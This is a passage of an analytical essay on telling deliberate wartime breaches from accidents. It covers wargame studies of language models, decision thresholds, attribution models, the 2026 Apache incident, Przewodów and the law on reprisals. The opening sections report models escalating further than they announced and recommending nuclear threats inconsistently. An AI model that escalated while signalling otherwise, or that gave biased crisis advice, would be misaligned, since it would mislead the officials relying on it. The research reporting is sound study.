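One model also made the opposite mistake, treating a deliberate breach as a loss of control. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. Payne attributes Claude's behaviour to a deliberate strategy, and GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively. An American official who blamed rogue commanders for Iran's attacks on shipping would have made a similar mistake if Tehran had in fact ordered them.

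The models' forecasts are a better measure of how well they understood each other, because Payne could compare each forecast with what happened next. He scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models never saw these numbers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points of the actual move | 66% | 59% | 51% |
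| Average size of error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average difference between actual and forecast move | −6 | +43 | −55 |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. A government that relied on either model for advice would have taken on its bias without choosing it. Claude's predictions had no bias on average, but they could still be badly wrong. In one game with a deadline, it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as weakening resolve, just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. Predicting an enemy's next move is also a different task from explaining the last one, so even an accurate forecaster might be poor at recognising accidents.

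Twenty-one games are too few to establish how any one model behaves, as Payne acknowledges. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more suspicious than human leaders would have been. Newer models have replaced the three he tested.

The game also gave players little reason to admit accidents. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its rival, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that admitted an accident would have given up a useful reputation for ruthlessness. In a real war, the same admission might save a truce that both sides wanted.

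The models also had no physical evidence to weigh, since an opponent's accident left no debris or radio traffic, and nobody could hold an inquiry. The games therefore show more about the models' initial assumptions than about how well they would judge a real breach after investigators had reported.

### Whether instructions change the answer

An experiment with an older model suggests that a reminder about mistakes can help. Elif Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and reported in 2023 that it refused to cooperate again after the other player defected once. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. The game is simple, with no casualties or territory at stake, but an adviser who learns that accidents are possible should change in the same direction.

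Other researchers have tried to make models generally less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

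| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not stated exactly | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |

The summary of research was the most relevant to judging intent, because it included a warning that adversaries might misinterpret the model's actions. It had the smallest effect, while a direct instruction to consider de-escalation had a far larger one. That instruction would also make the model hold back after a deliberate attack, so a lower escalation score doesn't show better judgement. The game began from a neutral situation, and the model did not have to tell accidents from attacks.

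Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that users can easily change a model's behaviour. But they tested only one small model, and it still became more aggressive over the 14 days under every treatment. A government choosing an adviser for real crises would also want to know how often the gentler version excused a deliberate breach.

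AI models can give different answers when asked the same question about escalation more than once. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 invented scenarios, varying which country each model advised and the wording of some questions. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could wrongly assume that the model would always give that answer.

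A model that answers consistently can still give dangerous advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five matching answers 72 per cent of the time, more than any other model. It was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, though it did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers recommended nuclear threats or use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Wording that said the country's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the share significantly for only three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may be appropriate, since some governments do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

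They varied the country that the model was advising, but judging whether a breach was deliberate depends on assumptions about the enemy. A researcher could adapt their method by giving a model the same crater, radar track and denial several times and changing only the name of the accused country. Some change in the answer would be reasonable if one country's missiles stray more often than another's. A change larger than that difference justifies would suggest that the model's answer depended on the country's reputation instead of the evidence.

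Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options did not let a model ask for more information. Waiting for more information may be the best advice available to a planner who has just heard that a missile crossed the border, but this test can't show whether a model would give it.

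## How sure must a planner be before answering in kind?

An adviser, human or AI, can at best give a planner a probability that the enemy's leaders ordered a breach. The planner still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on.

Let B be what the planner's side gains by answering an ordered breach, compared with holding back, and C what it loses by answering an innocent one. Most of B lies in the future breaches that punishment deters. C includes the limit itself, which the enemy may then abandon. If *p* is the probability of an ordered breach, answering is the better choice when

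*p*B > (1 − *p*)C, or *p* > C/(B + C).

The fraction on the right is the evidence threshold. If a mistaken reply does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 3/4, so the planner should answer only if he is more than 75 per cent sure. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. It is 50 per cent if they are equal and 91 per cent if C is ten times B.

Nobody can measure B or C precisely, but officials who use the formula have to state what they are assuming about them. A minister who wants to strike at 60 per cent is implying that a mistake would do at most one and a half times as much harm as a correct strike would do good. In the earlier example of the shelled post, where the probability of an ordered breach was finally put at 14 per cent, a reply would make sense only if the harm from a mistake were less than about a sixth of the benefit of a correct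 strike.

The formula is hard to apply to unauthorised breaches. Under the argument for strict liability, punishing leaders for an unauthorised breach may still do some good, so a planner could treat that as a smaller mistake than punishing them for a navigational error.

### Milder and harsher replies

A harsher reply usually raises both B and C, but C tends to rise faster because the enemy can overlook a mistaken protest more easily than a mistaken air raid. These figures are invented:

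| Reply | Gain if the breach was ordered | Loss if it was innocent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and demand for an inquiry | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Strike on one military target | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Answer in kind | 10 | 30 | 75% |

Each threshold compares one reply with doing nothing. A planner who has all three replies available should choose the one with the highest expected value, which changes the thresholds. The limited strike beats the protest only if he is more than 57 per cent sure that the breach was deliberate, and answering in kind beats the limited strike only above 81 per cent. A planner who is 78 per cent sure would answer in kind if his only alternative were doing nothing, but he does better with the limited strike.

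C is lower when a reply can be reversed. A government can reopen a border crossing or resume suspended talks once it learns of its mistake, but it can't undo the bombing of a town. If the planner could repair three-quarters of the harm from a mistaken reply in kind, C would fall from 30 to 7.5, and the planner would need to be only 43 per cent sure, rather than 75 per cent, to choose that reply over doing nothing.

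The mildest replies can also produce evidence. A protest gives the enemy a chance to explain, and a demand for an inquiry tests whether he will cooperate. A warning is easy to give, but it can limit a government's choices later. President Johnson's warning to North Vietnam after the first attack in the Gulf of Tonkin probably made it harder for him to wait when the false report of a second attack arrived two days after the first.

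### What waiting is worth

A planner can usually postpone a strike but can't undo one, so waiting is valuable if new evidence might change the decision.

Suppose that B is 1 and C is 3, and that an inquiry will report in a week. It will blame the enemy's leaders 90 per cent of the time if they ordered the breach and 10 per cent of the time if they did not. A planner who is now 80 per cent sure expects a net gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from answering at once. If he waits and answers only when the inquiry blames the leaders, he expects 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.66. Although he is already above the threshold, he should wait unless the delay would lose him more than the difference, 0.46.

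| Probability of an ordered breach now | Best result without waiting | Result if he waits | Most that delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 (hold back) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 (hold back) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0 (either) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 (answer) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.80 (answer) | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Waiting for an inquiry helps a planner most when he is exactly at the threshold for answering in kind. If he is less than 25 per cent sure that the breach was deliberate, or more than about 96 per cent sure, this inquiry is worthless because he would make the same choice whatever it reported.

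Delay carries several risks. The enemy may attack again, move the forces that the planner meant to hit, or conclude that it will go unpunished. A reply that comes months later may also look like a new attack. These risks vary greatly. If the planner's target is a radar station, it will probably still be there next week, but if the breach may be the start of a surprise attack on his airfields, an hour could be too long to wait. He can make waiting safer by dispersing his aircraft, though this may alarm the enemy.

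The planner also has to ask whether better evidence is coming. A radar record may be enough to show whose missile landed in a field, but showing who ordered the launch may require documents that the enemy will never release, in which case waiting adds little evidence.

### If the enemy knows the threshold

If an enemy knows that a planner will answer in kind only when more than 75 per cent sure that a breach was deliberate, it can try to make every breach look enough like an accident to keep the planner only 70 per cent sure. It could then go on breaching the limits without being answered in kind.

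Milder replies partly solve this problem. On the figures above, a planner who is 70 per cent sure that a breach was deliberate should hit one military target, so the enemy loses something for each ambiguous breach. The planner can also keep his exact threshold for the full reply secret. If the enemy knows only that it lies between 50 and 90 per cent, with every value equally likely, then as far as the enemy can tell, a breach that the planner judges 70 per cent likely to be deliberate has an even chance of provoking the full reply.

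The planner should also judge the breaches together, as with any run of supposed accidents. If five breaches were each 70 per cent likely to be deliberate, and their causes were unrelated, the chance that all five were innocent would be about one in 400. But causes are often related, and a single faulty batch of missiles could explain all five. Many breaches with evidence just short of the threshold should still make the planner suspicious, because there is no reason for accidents to stay at a level that suits the enemy.

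### Several suspects and one defender

The formula treats *p* as a fact that the planner discovers. In practice *p* also depends on how often his enemies attack, and they decide that partly by guessing how he will respond. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model of this problem with cyberattacks in mind. It has several potential attackers and one defender, and works as follows:

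1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. Nobody else knows exactly how much he would gain by it.
2. He attacks if his gain, *x*, exceeds the increase in his chance of suffering retaliation. The model sets the harm from retaliation at 1.
3. The defender sees a signal. It may miss an attack, point to the wrong attacker or report an attack when there was none.
4. The defender works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty, using both the signal and what it expects of each of them. It may then retaliate against one or more of them.

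Retaliating against a guilty party brings the defender a benefit *y*, which lies between 0 and 1, and retaliating against an innocent party brings *y* − 1, a loss. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. This is the same evidence threshold as before, with B = *y* and C = 1 − *y*. The attackers don't know *y* exactly, so they can't tell exactly how much proof the defender needs.

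Baliga and colleagues' main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If North Korea launches more cyberattacks, the United States will suspect it more often when the evidence is ambiguous, and will suspect everyone else less. The others then have less to fear and attack more. The paper gives the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed a cyberattack through North Korean addresses. It also shows that an attacker choosing whom to impersonate will prefer a rival who is aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe that the rival is guilty.

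### How better evidence can weaken deterrence

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies a third and mistakes a third for Israeli ones. Better sensors then let Iran detect every Israeli attack, but it mistakes the ones it used to miss for Saudi attacks.

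| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Probability that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Israel attacks when it can | 80% of the time | Always |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% of the time | Always |

Deterrence collapses in stages. Once some Israeli attacks look Saudi, Iran can be only 38 per cent sure that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli falls to 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating for those too. That leaves Israel free to attack whenever it can. Iran would have been better off not seeing the ambiguous attacks.

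Seeking certainty can also lead to more attacks, even with only one suspect. In another of their examples, the defender must be 50 per cent sure of guilt before retaliating. An alarm follows three in four attacks, but also goes off in one in four cases when nobody attacked. The attacker strikes at a quarter of his opportunities, and the defender answers two alarms in three. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of computer code that proves guilt and appears in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack. The defender answers only one in three of those alarms, and the attacker strikes at a third of his opportunities instead of a quarter.

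The same could happen in a war if a government learned to intercept a minority of its enemy's launch orders. Officials would start to ask why they had no intercept for the latest attack, and an enemy who knew this would worry less about retaliation for attacks without one. But the extra evidence would also make retaliation more accurate, so the government would be worse off overall only if being attacked did it enough harm. The enemy must also know roughly how good the government's intelligence is, because better evidence that the enemy doesn't know about can only help the government.

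In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose author is obvious. A government trying to protect a truce should probably start by reducing false alarms, because that also reduces mistaken replies.

### Promising a reply in advance

Retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so a defender who decides only then will ignore one benefit of retaliating, which is discouraging attackers who expect it. If the defender can commit beforehand, for instance through a published doctrine or standing orders to commanders, it should promise to retaliate in some cases where it would otherwise hold back. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker then attacks more often, and attackers generally attack less.

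But the defender should not promise to be harsher after every signal. When a strong threat deters most real attacks, a larger share of the remaining weak signals are false alarms. The best policy can therefore be to retaliate more after clear evidence and less after ambiguous evidence. The defender should also direct the extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter. These are not always the most aggressive ones, because a slightly higher chance of punishment will not deter an enemy who would attack regardless.

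The model also counts against the milder replies recommended above. Adding a less destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal can weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use it in place of the stronger one. For example, the enemy whom the planner was 78 per cent sure about now suffers a limited strike instead of a full one. By the same reasoning, Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. In their model the attacker never hits back, but in a war he usually can. A planner who gives up limited replies to look more threatening may therefore end up with a wider war after his first mistake.

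### From cyberattacks to militias and allies

Baliga and colleagues suggest that their model also applies to conventional wars and to counterinsurgency, where several factions could be responsible for an attack. A war between two governments can also have many suspects if each has allies and militias. After the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, for example, Saudi Arabia had to decide whether to blame the Houthis, who claimed it, or Iran, which denied it. The model can also cover a rogue faction inside a government's own forces by treating the faction as a separate attacker. A faction that often fires without permission draws suspicion away from its government, so the government can order a few breaches of its own and let the faction take the blame.

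An accident can count as a false alarm, because the defender sees what looks like an attack when nobody decided to attack. But in the model, the number of false alarms does not depend on what the attackers choose. In a war, a government that fires more missiles will have more accidents, though it can reduce the number of accidents by taking more care.

The model also treats attackers as indifferent to one another, but a government that arms a militia may order it to attack so that the militia suffers the retaliation. The defender often can't punish suspects separately either. A strike on an Iranian radar does the same damage to Iran whether the president, a general or a local commander ordered the breach. Finally, the model doesn't include a truce that a reply could end. A planner can include the truce's value in C, but the model does not follow what happens after the truce collapses. The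 model is therefore most useful for showing how suspicion of one party protects another, and is a poor guide to whether a particular reply would start a spiral of escalation.

### The Apache off Oman, June 2026

An American Apache helicopter crashed off Oman at about 3.30 am local time on 9 June 2026. The ceasefire that the United States and Iran had agreed in April was weakening. Iran and Israel had exchanged fire that weekend and stopped only the day before the crash, after an appeal from President Trump (LBC's *Trump says US will ‘respond’ after accusing Iran of downing Apache helicopter* (2026)). The two crew members spent about two hours in the water before a drone boat rescued them.

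US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the cause of a US Army helicopter's loss was under investigation. Later that day Trump blamed Iran and wrote that the United States "must, of necessity, respond" (WXXI News, *Trump vows to respond after Iran downed a U.S. Army helicopter*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told Al Jazeera there had been "no deliberate targeting". Iran International's *Araghchi to US* (2026) reported his denial minutes before American aircraft attacked.

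The American strikes began less than 22 hours after the helicopter crashed, hitting air defences, radars and ground control stations near the Strait of Hormuz. By then American investigators had concluded that an Iranian drone hit the helicopter, but had not determined whether anyone meant it to, a US official said in Axios' *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after helicopter downing* (2026). Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American bases in the region. The two sides exchanged fire for two nights before Qatari and Pakistani mediators brought them back to negotiations, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Iranian drone nearly killed US Apache pilots near Hormuz, reignited war*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The two sides signed a truce on 17 June. The Journal's account added details of the crash, but no finding about intent.

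The evidence on intent was mixed. The drone was a Shahed, a type designed to hit targets on the surface, so a retired American colonel, Peter Mansoor, thought the hit was either an accident or a new tactic (Raw Story's *Military expert flags detail in Iran's strike on US helicopter* (2026)). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Iran had recently been launching drones into the strait in retaliation for American strikes on tankers. The helicopter was looking for such drones to protect shipping, which made a collision more likely than it would be elsewhere. The drone exploded directly in front of the cockpit and part of it lodged inside, but either an accidental collision or an aimed hit could have caused that.

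By the invented table, even the limited strike would have been premature if a planner had put the chance of a deliberate hit at 40 per cent. But whether Iran meant to hit the helicopter mattered less if the breach was launching armed drones into a shipping lane, which was almost certainly deliberate. CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026) used both justifications, first tying the strikes to the helicopter and then calling them a proportional response to attacks on American forces and commercial ships. Destroying control stations could also protect the next helicopter, whether or not the first was hit deliberately, though Iran's retaliation put other Americans at risk.

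Waiting a few days would probably have done little harm, since the crew were safe and the radars were fixed in place. But it might not have revealed much either, because the drone operators' orders were in Iran. Full military inquiries are also slow. The US Army did not brief bereaved families on its inquiry into a 1 March drone strike in Kuwait until mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, even though nobody doubted that Iran had intended that strike. Trump's public promise to respond made even a short delay harder.

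American officials meant the strikes as a warning and did not expect them to derail the talks, according to a CNN report relayed by Iran International. They were right, but Ben Ari notes that the helicopter crew's survival may have helped prevent a far wider escalation. The two men jumped clear seconds before the helicopter sank. Because the good outcome may have depended partly on their escape, it is weak evidence that the United States judged the risk correctly.

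### Przewodów, November 2022

Poland and its allies needed about as long to decide not to retaliate for the missile that hit Przewodów on 15 November 2022. Russia was the first suspect. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the report the next day. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Late on the night of the strike, Poland's foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador to explain.

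Poland also put some military units on higher alert and discussed asking for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. These steps made sense whether the missile was Russian or Ukrainian, and Poland could reverse all of them. Within hours President Joe Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. On 16 November Poland's president and NATO's secretary general both said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. Poland then decided it didn't need the consultations.

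A planner would have needed to be much surer here than in the Apache case, because a NATO attack on Russian forces might have started a war between nuclear powers. In the Apache case, the United States was already exchanging fire with Iran and chose a limited strike. If a mistaken reply would do fifty times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the planner would need to be 98 per cent sure.

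Waiting also gave governments more information in the Polish case than in the Apache case. They first needed to know whose missile it was, and the alliance could determine that from its own tracking data without Russia's help. Governments knew enough to decide within a day, long before the prosecutors' findings became public. In the Apache case, American investigators answered the equivalent question just as quickly, but they still faced the harder question of whether the enemy had meant to do it.

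NATO governments could also have been biased toward the innocent explanation, because a Russian attack would have forced them to choose between a dangerous reply and an embarrassing failure to respond. The missile's range later supported their conclusion, but a planner who badly wants to avoid a war should check the evidence for an accident as carefully as the evidence for an attack.

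## What standard of proof does the law set for reprisals?

The missile that hit Przewodów was Ukrainian, so NATO's governments never had to settle what the law would have let them do to Russia. When a government does blame its enemy for a breach, what the law allows depends as much on what the government plans to attack as on how sure it is that the enemy was responsible.

Many mutual limits go beyond what the law requires. Suppose two countries at war agree to spare each other's capitals, and one breaks the agreement. The other may then bomb an army headquarters in the enemy's capital, because a headquarters is a lawful target. The laws of war don't require proof first, though the country may want it for its own reasons.

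Armistices have their own rules under the regulations attached to the Hague Convention of 1907. If one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. If private persons violated it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and compensation. The regulations don't specify how to treat a violation by a disobedient army unit, or how sure a government must be about who broke the armistice.

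A belligerent reprisal is an act of war that would otherwise be illegal, but that the law excuses under narrow conditions because it responds to an earlier violation by the enemy.

### The conditions and the forbidden targets

In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Rule 145 of the study, which Doctors Without Borders reproduces in its Guide to Humanitarian Law, subjects reprisals to "stringent conditions". The study's commentary lists five:

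1. The enemy has already committed a serious violation of the laws of war, and the government acts only to make it obey them.
2. The government has no lawful way left to achieve this.
3. The reprisal is proportionate to the violation.
4. The decision comes from the highest level of government.
5. The reprisal ends as soon as the enemy complies.

None of these conditions specifies how sure the government must be that the enemy committed the violation. The Lieber Code, which the Union army received during the American Civil War, came closer by allowing retaliation only after "careful inquiry into the real occurrence". Darcy (2003), in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, counts it among the early codes that required retaliation to be proportionate and a last resort.

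The ICRC study also rules out reprisals against reprisals. This rule should prevent a spiral of retaliation, but it may not if the first reprisal was based on a mistake. Suppose a gun crew takes proper care, but one of its shells still strays into a town. The other side thinks the crew aimed at civilians and responds with a forbidden weapon. That response is the first real violation, so the crew's government may lawfully carry out a reprisal. The other side, still believing that it acted within the law, will regard this as an illegal counter-reprisal.

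Treaties also forbid reprisals against most targets. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 ban them against the wounded, prisoners of war, medical staff, hospitals and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban to the civilian population, cultural objects, the environment, infrastructure that people need to survive, and installations containing dangerous forces, such as dams (Rymarczyk, 2025). The ICRC says all these reprisals are always prohibited. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, has been reluctant to accept that customary law forbids every reprisal against civilians.

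A government bound by these treaties may use some forbidden methods against enemy forces in reprisal, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans gas "under any circumstances", even in response to a proven gas attack. In civil wars, neither side has a right to reprisals under Rule 148.

### What Britain would have to prove

Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998 but tried to keep a right of reprisal. In its statement, available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database, Britain claims the right to respond to "serious and deliberate attacks" on civilians or certain protected objects with measures that the Protocol forbids, as far as it considers them necessary to make the enemy stop. It must first issue a formal warning that the enemy disregards, and the highest level of government must make the decision. The measures must be proportionate, comply with the Geneva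 Conventions and end when the violations end.

A British planner would therefore have to show that the enemy attacked civilians deliberately, not just that an enemy shell killed them. A stray shell isn't a deliberate attack on civilians, and neither is a raid on a depot that kills people living nearby. The statement leaves open whose intention counts. Its reference to attacks by an "adverse party" suggests a decision by the enemy's government or high command, but a minister could argue that the term also covers a colonel who shells a village on purpose.

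The requirement of purpose favours the narrower reading. Britain may act only to compel the enemy to stop, so its planners need some reason to think that the enemy's leaders can stop the attacks. The warning would help, because leaders who knew nothing about the colonel would learn about him from it. If the attacks continued, the planners would still have to work out whether the leaders were unwilling or unable to prevent them.

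Other governments used different words when they ratified. France referred to "grave, clear and deliberate" violations, and Germany and Italy to "serious and systematic" ones. A systematic violation seems easier to prove than a deliberate one, since outsiders can count attacks more easily than they can establish intent. But the count can mislead, as in 1941, when British crews ordered to hit factories scattered their bombs over whole districts.

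In the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024), the legal scholar Lindsay Moir argues that Britain's reservation is invalid because a state may not attach a reservation that defeats a treaty's purpose, and the Protocol exists largely to protect civilians. No state has objected to the reservation, but Moir says governments often ignore reservations they dislike. He adds that Mexico and East Germany warned during the negotiations that a reservation on this point would undermine the Protocol.

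The United States objects that the ban removes a deterrent. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1987 that an enemy could deliberately attack American civilians while the law forbade the United States to reply in kind. Moir has the better legal argument, since Britain could have refused to ratify. Sofaer's argument is about what works in practice, and it assumes that the government can tell a deliberate attack from an accident. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, also by Moir, adds that reprisals usually strike people who had no part in the violation and tend to fail as a means of enforcement.

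### Responsibility for acts that nobody ordered

A state can be legally responsible for an attack that its leaders never wanted. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each side responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The ICRC calls a state "strictly responsible" for its soldiers. Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, covers officials more generally. If they act in their official capacity, their conduct counts as the state's even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

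Iran therefore answers for the ships its forces hit in July 2026, even if the president and the head of the Revolutionary Guards knew nothing beforehand. The victim must prove more if the attacker was a militia outside the armed forces. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, requires proof that the state had effective control of the operation in which the violation occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control of the group, which is easier to show.

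Responsibility for an act doesn't settle whether the act broke a rule, or whether the victim may hit back. For harm to civilians, the explanations of an apparent breach lead to different answers:

| Explanation | Does the accused state answer for the act? | Does it open the way to a reprisal? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered breach | Yes | Possibly, if the other conditions hold |
| Unauthorised breach | Yes | Doubtful while its leaders are trying to stop it |
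| Error despite proper care | Yes, but it may have broken no rule | No |
| Lawful collateral damage | Yes, but it broke no rule | No |
| Staged incident | No | No |

An error can still break other rules. The American pilots who strafed Sukhaya Rechka violated Soviet territory whether or not they knew where they were. A state responsible for a breach must usually stop, give assurances and pay compensation, and the United States offered to pay for both of its errors in 1950. A state may have to compensate its enemy for an accident even though the enemy gains no right to retaliate. The law on compensation therefore supports the policy case for strict liability more than the law on reprisals does.

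### How much proof courts have demanded

International courts have no fixed standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes the approach of the International Court of Justice as highly flexible. In a thesis on the Court's practice, Bills finds that judges ask for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations and "sufficient" evidence in other cases. The judges have never said what probabilities these terms correspond to.

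The Court's first case, Corfu Channel, arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. In 1949 the judges said that such a grave charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached. But they recognised that a victim can rarely get direct proof from another state's territory, so they let Britain rely on inferences that left "no room" for reasonable doubt. After naval experts visited the coast and tested what a lookout could see at night, the Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and was responsible for not warning the ships.

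Britain won without proving who laid the mines or why, because it could prove the lesser charge that Albania knew about them and gave no warning. A planner can also look for a lesser charge, since it may be possible to prove within days that a state knew of a danger and gave no warning, but not that it ordered the attack. The lesser charge will usually justify a milder reply. The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for evidence without permission.

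The ICJ was less willing to draw inferences in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Its 2007 judgment required "fully conclusive" evidence both that the crime took place and that Serbia was responsible. A pattern of atrocities would prove genocidal intent only if there was no other possible explanation for it. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but not that Serbia had directed them. Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, and the Court declined to order it to produce the full text. The Court did hold Serbia responsible on the lesser charge of failing to prevent the genocide.

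The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which judged both sides' conduct in their 1998–2000 war, required "clear and convincing" evidence. It rejected the stricter standard of a criminal trial because it wasn't sending anyone to prison. One claim concerned an attack on 5 June 1998, when Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood of Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, and hit a school. Ethiopia counted 53 dead and called the attack deliberate.

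The commission disagreed, because Eritrea had few aircraft and good reason to use them against the military airport at Mekele, and it had to fear that Ethiopia would attack Eritrean civilians in return if it attacked Ethiopian ones. But bombs from two sorties had fallen in the same neighbourhood, and in 2004, nearly six years after the raid, the commission held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions. On this evidence, a government that had treated the bombing as an ordered attack on a school would have been wrong about Eritrea's intention, even though Eritrea had broken the law.

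### A missile and a mine in the Gulf

The Oil Platforms case is the closest the ICJ has come to reviewing a planner's decision to strike back. During the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, on 16 October 1987. The American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine on 14 April 1988. The United States blamed Iran each time and attacked Iranian oil platforms, three days after the missile strike and four days after the mine strike, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003).

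The United States justified its use of force as self-defence, not reprisal. The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, and outside an armed conflict a wish to punish doesn't excuse it. The ICJ (2003) therefore required the United States to show that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, and that its response was necessary and proportionate. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile, but the judges did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the American argument failed if the evidence against Iran was insufficient.

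The evidence about the missile was weaker than it had seemed in 1987. Nobody had recovered fragments from the tanker, and satellite pictures of the supposed launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the direction of flight. Iran's president had threatened the United States three months before the attack, but that did not prove Iran carried out any later attack. Several shipping publications had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know their sources, and it repeated its earlier warning that widespread reports may all come from a single source.

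The evidence about the mine was stronger. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of mines that American forces had discovered aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines.

A planner might reasonably have reached a different conclusion about the missile. The American Society of International Law notes that Iran's forces reportedly carried out more than a third of about 550 attacks on shipping during the war. A planner who started with a one in three chance that Iran fired, and judged the evidence eight times as likely if it had as if it had not, would have been 80 per cent sure. That is above a 75 per cent threshold, but hardly conclusive. If "conclusive" means 95 per cent, a planner who adopted the Court's standard would be assuming that a mistaken strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct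 one does good.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), Higgins criticised her colleagues for not identifying the standard of proof they were applying. This matters to a planner because evidence that is "suggestive, but no more" could fail one standard and meet another.

The judges also considered the attackers' intended targets. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. They also found that the United States had not shown that the mine that struck another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, in July 1987 was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship", or other American vessels.

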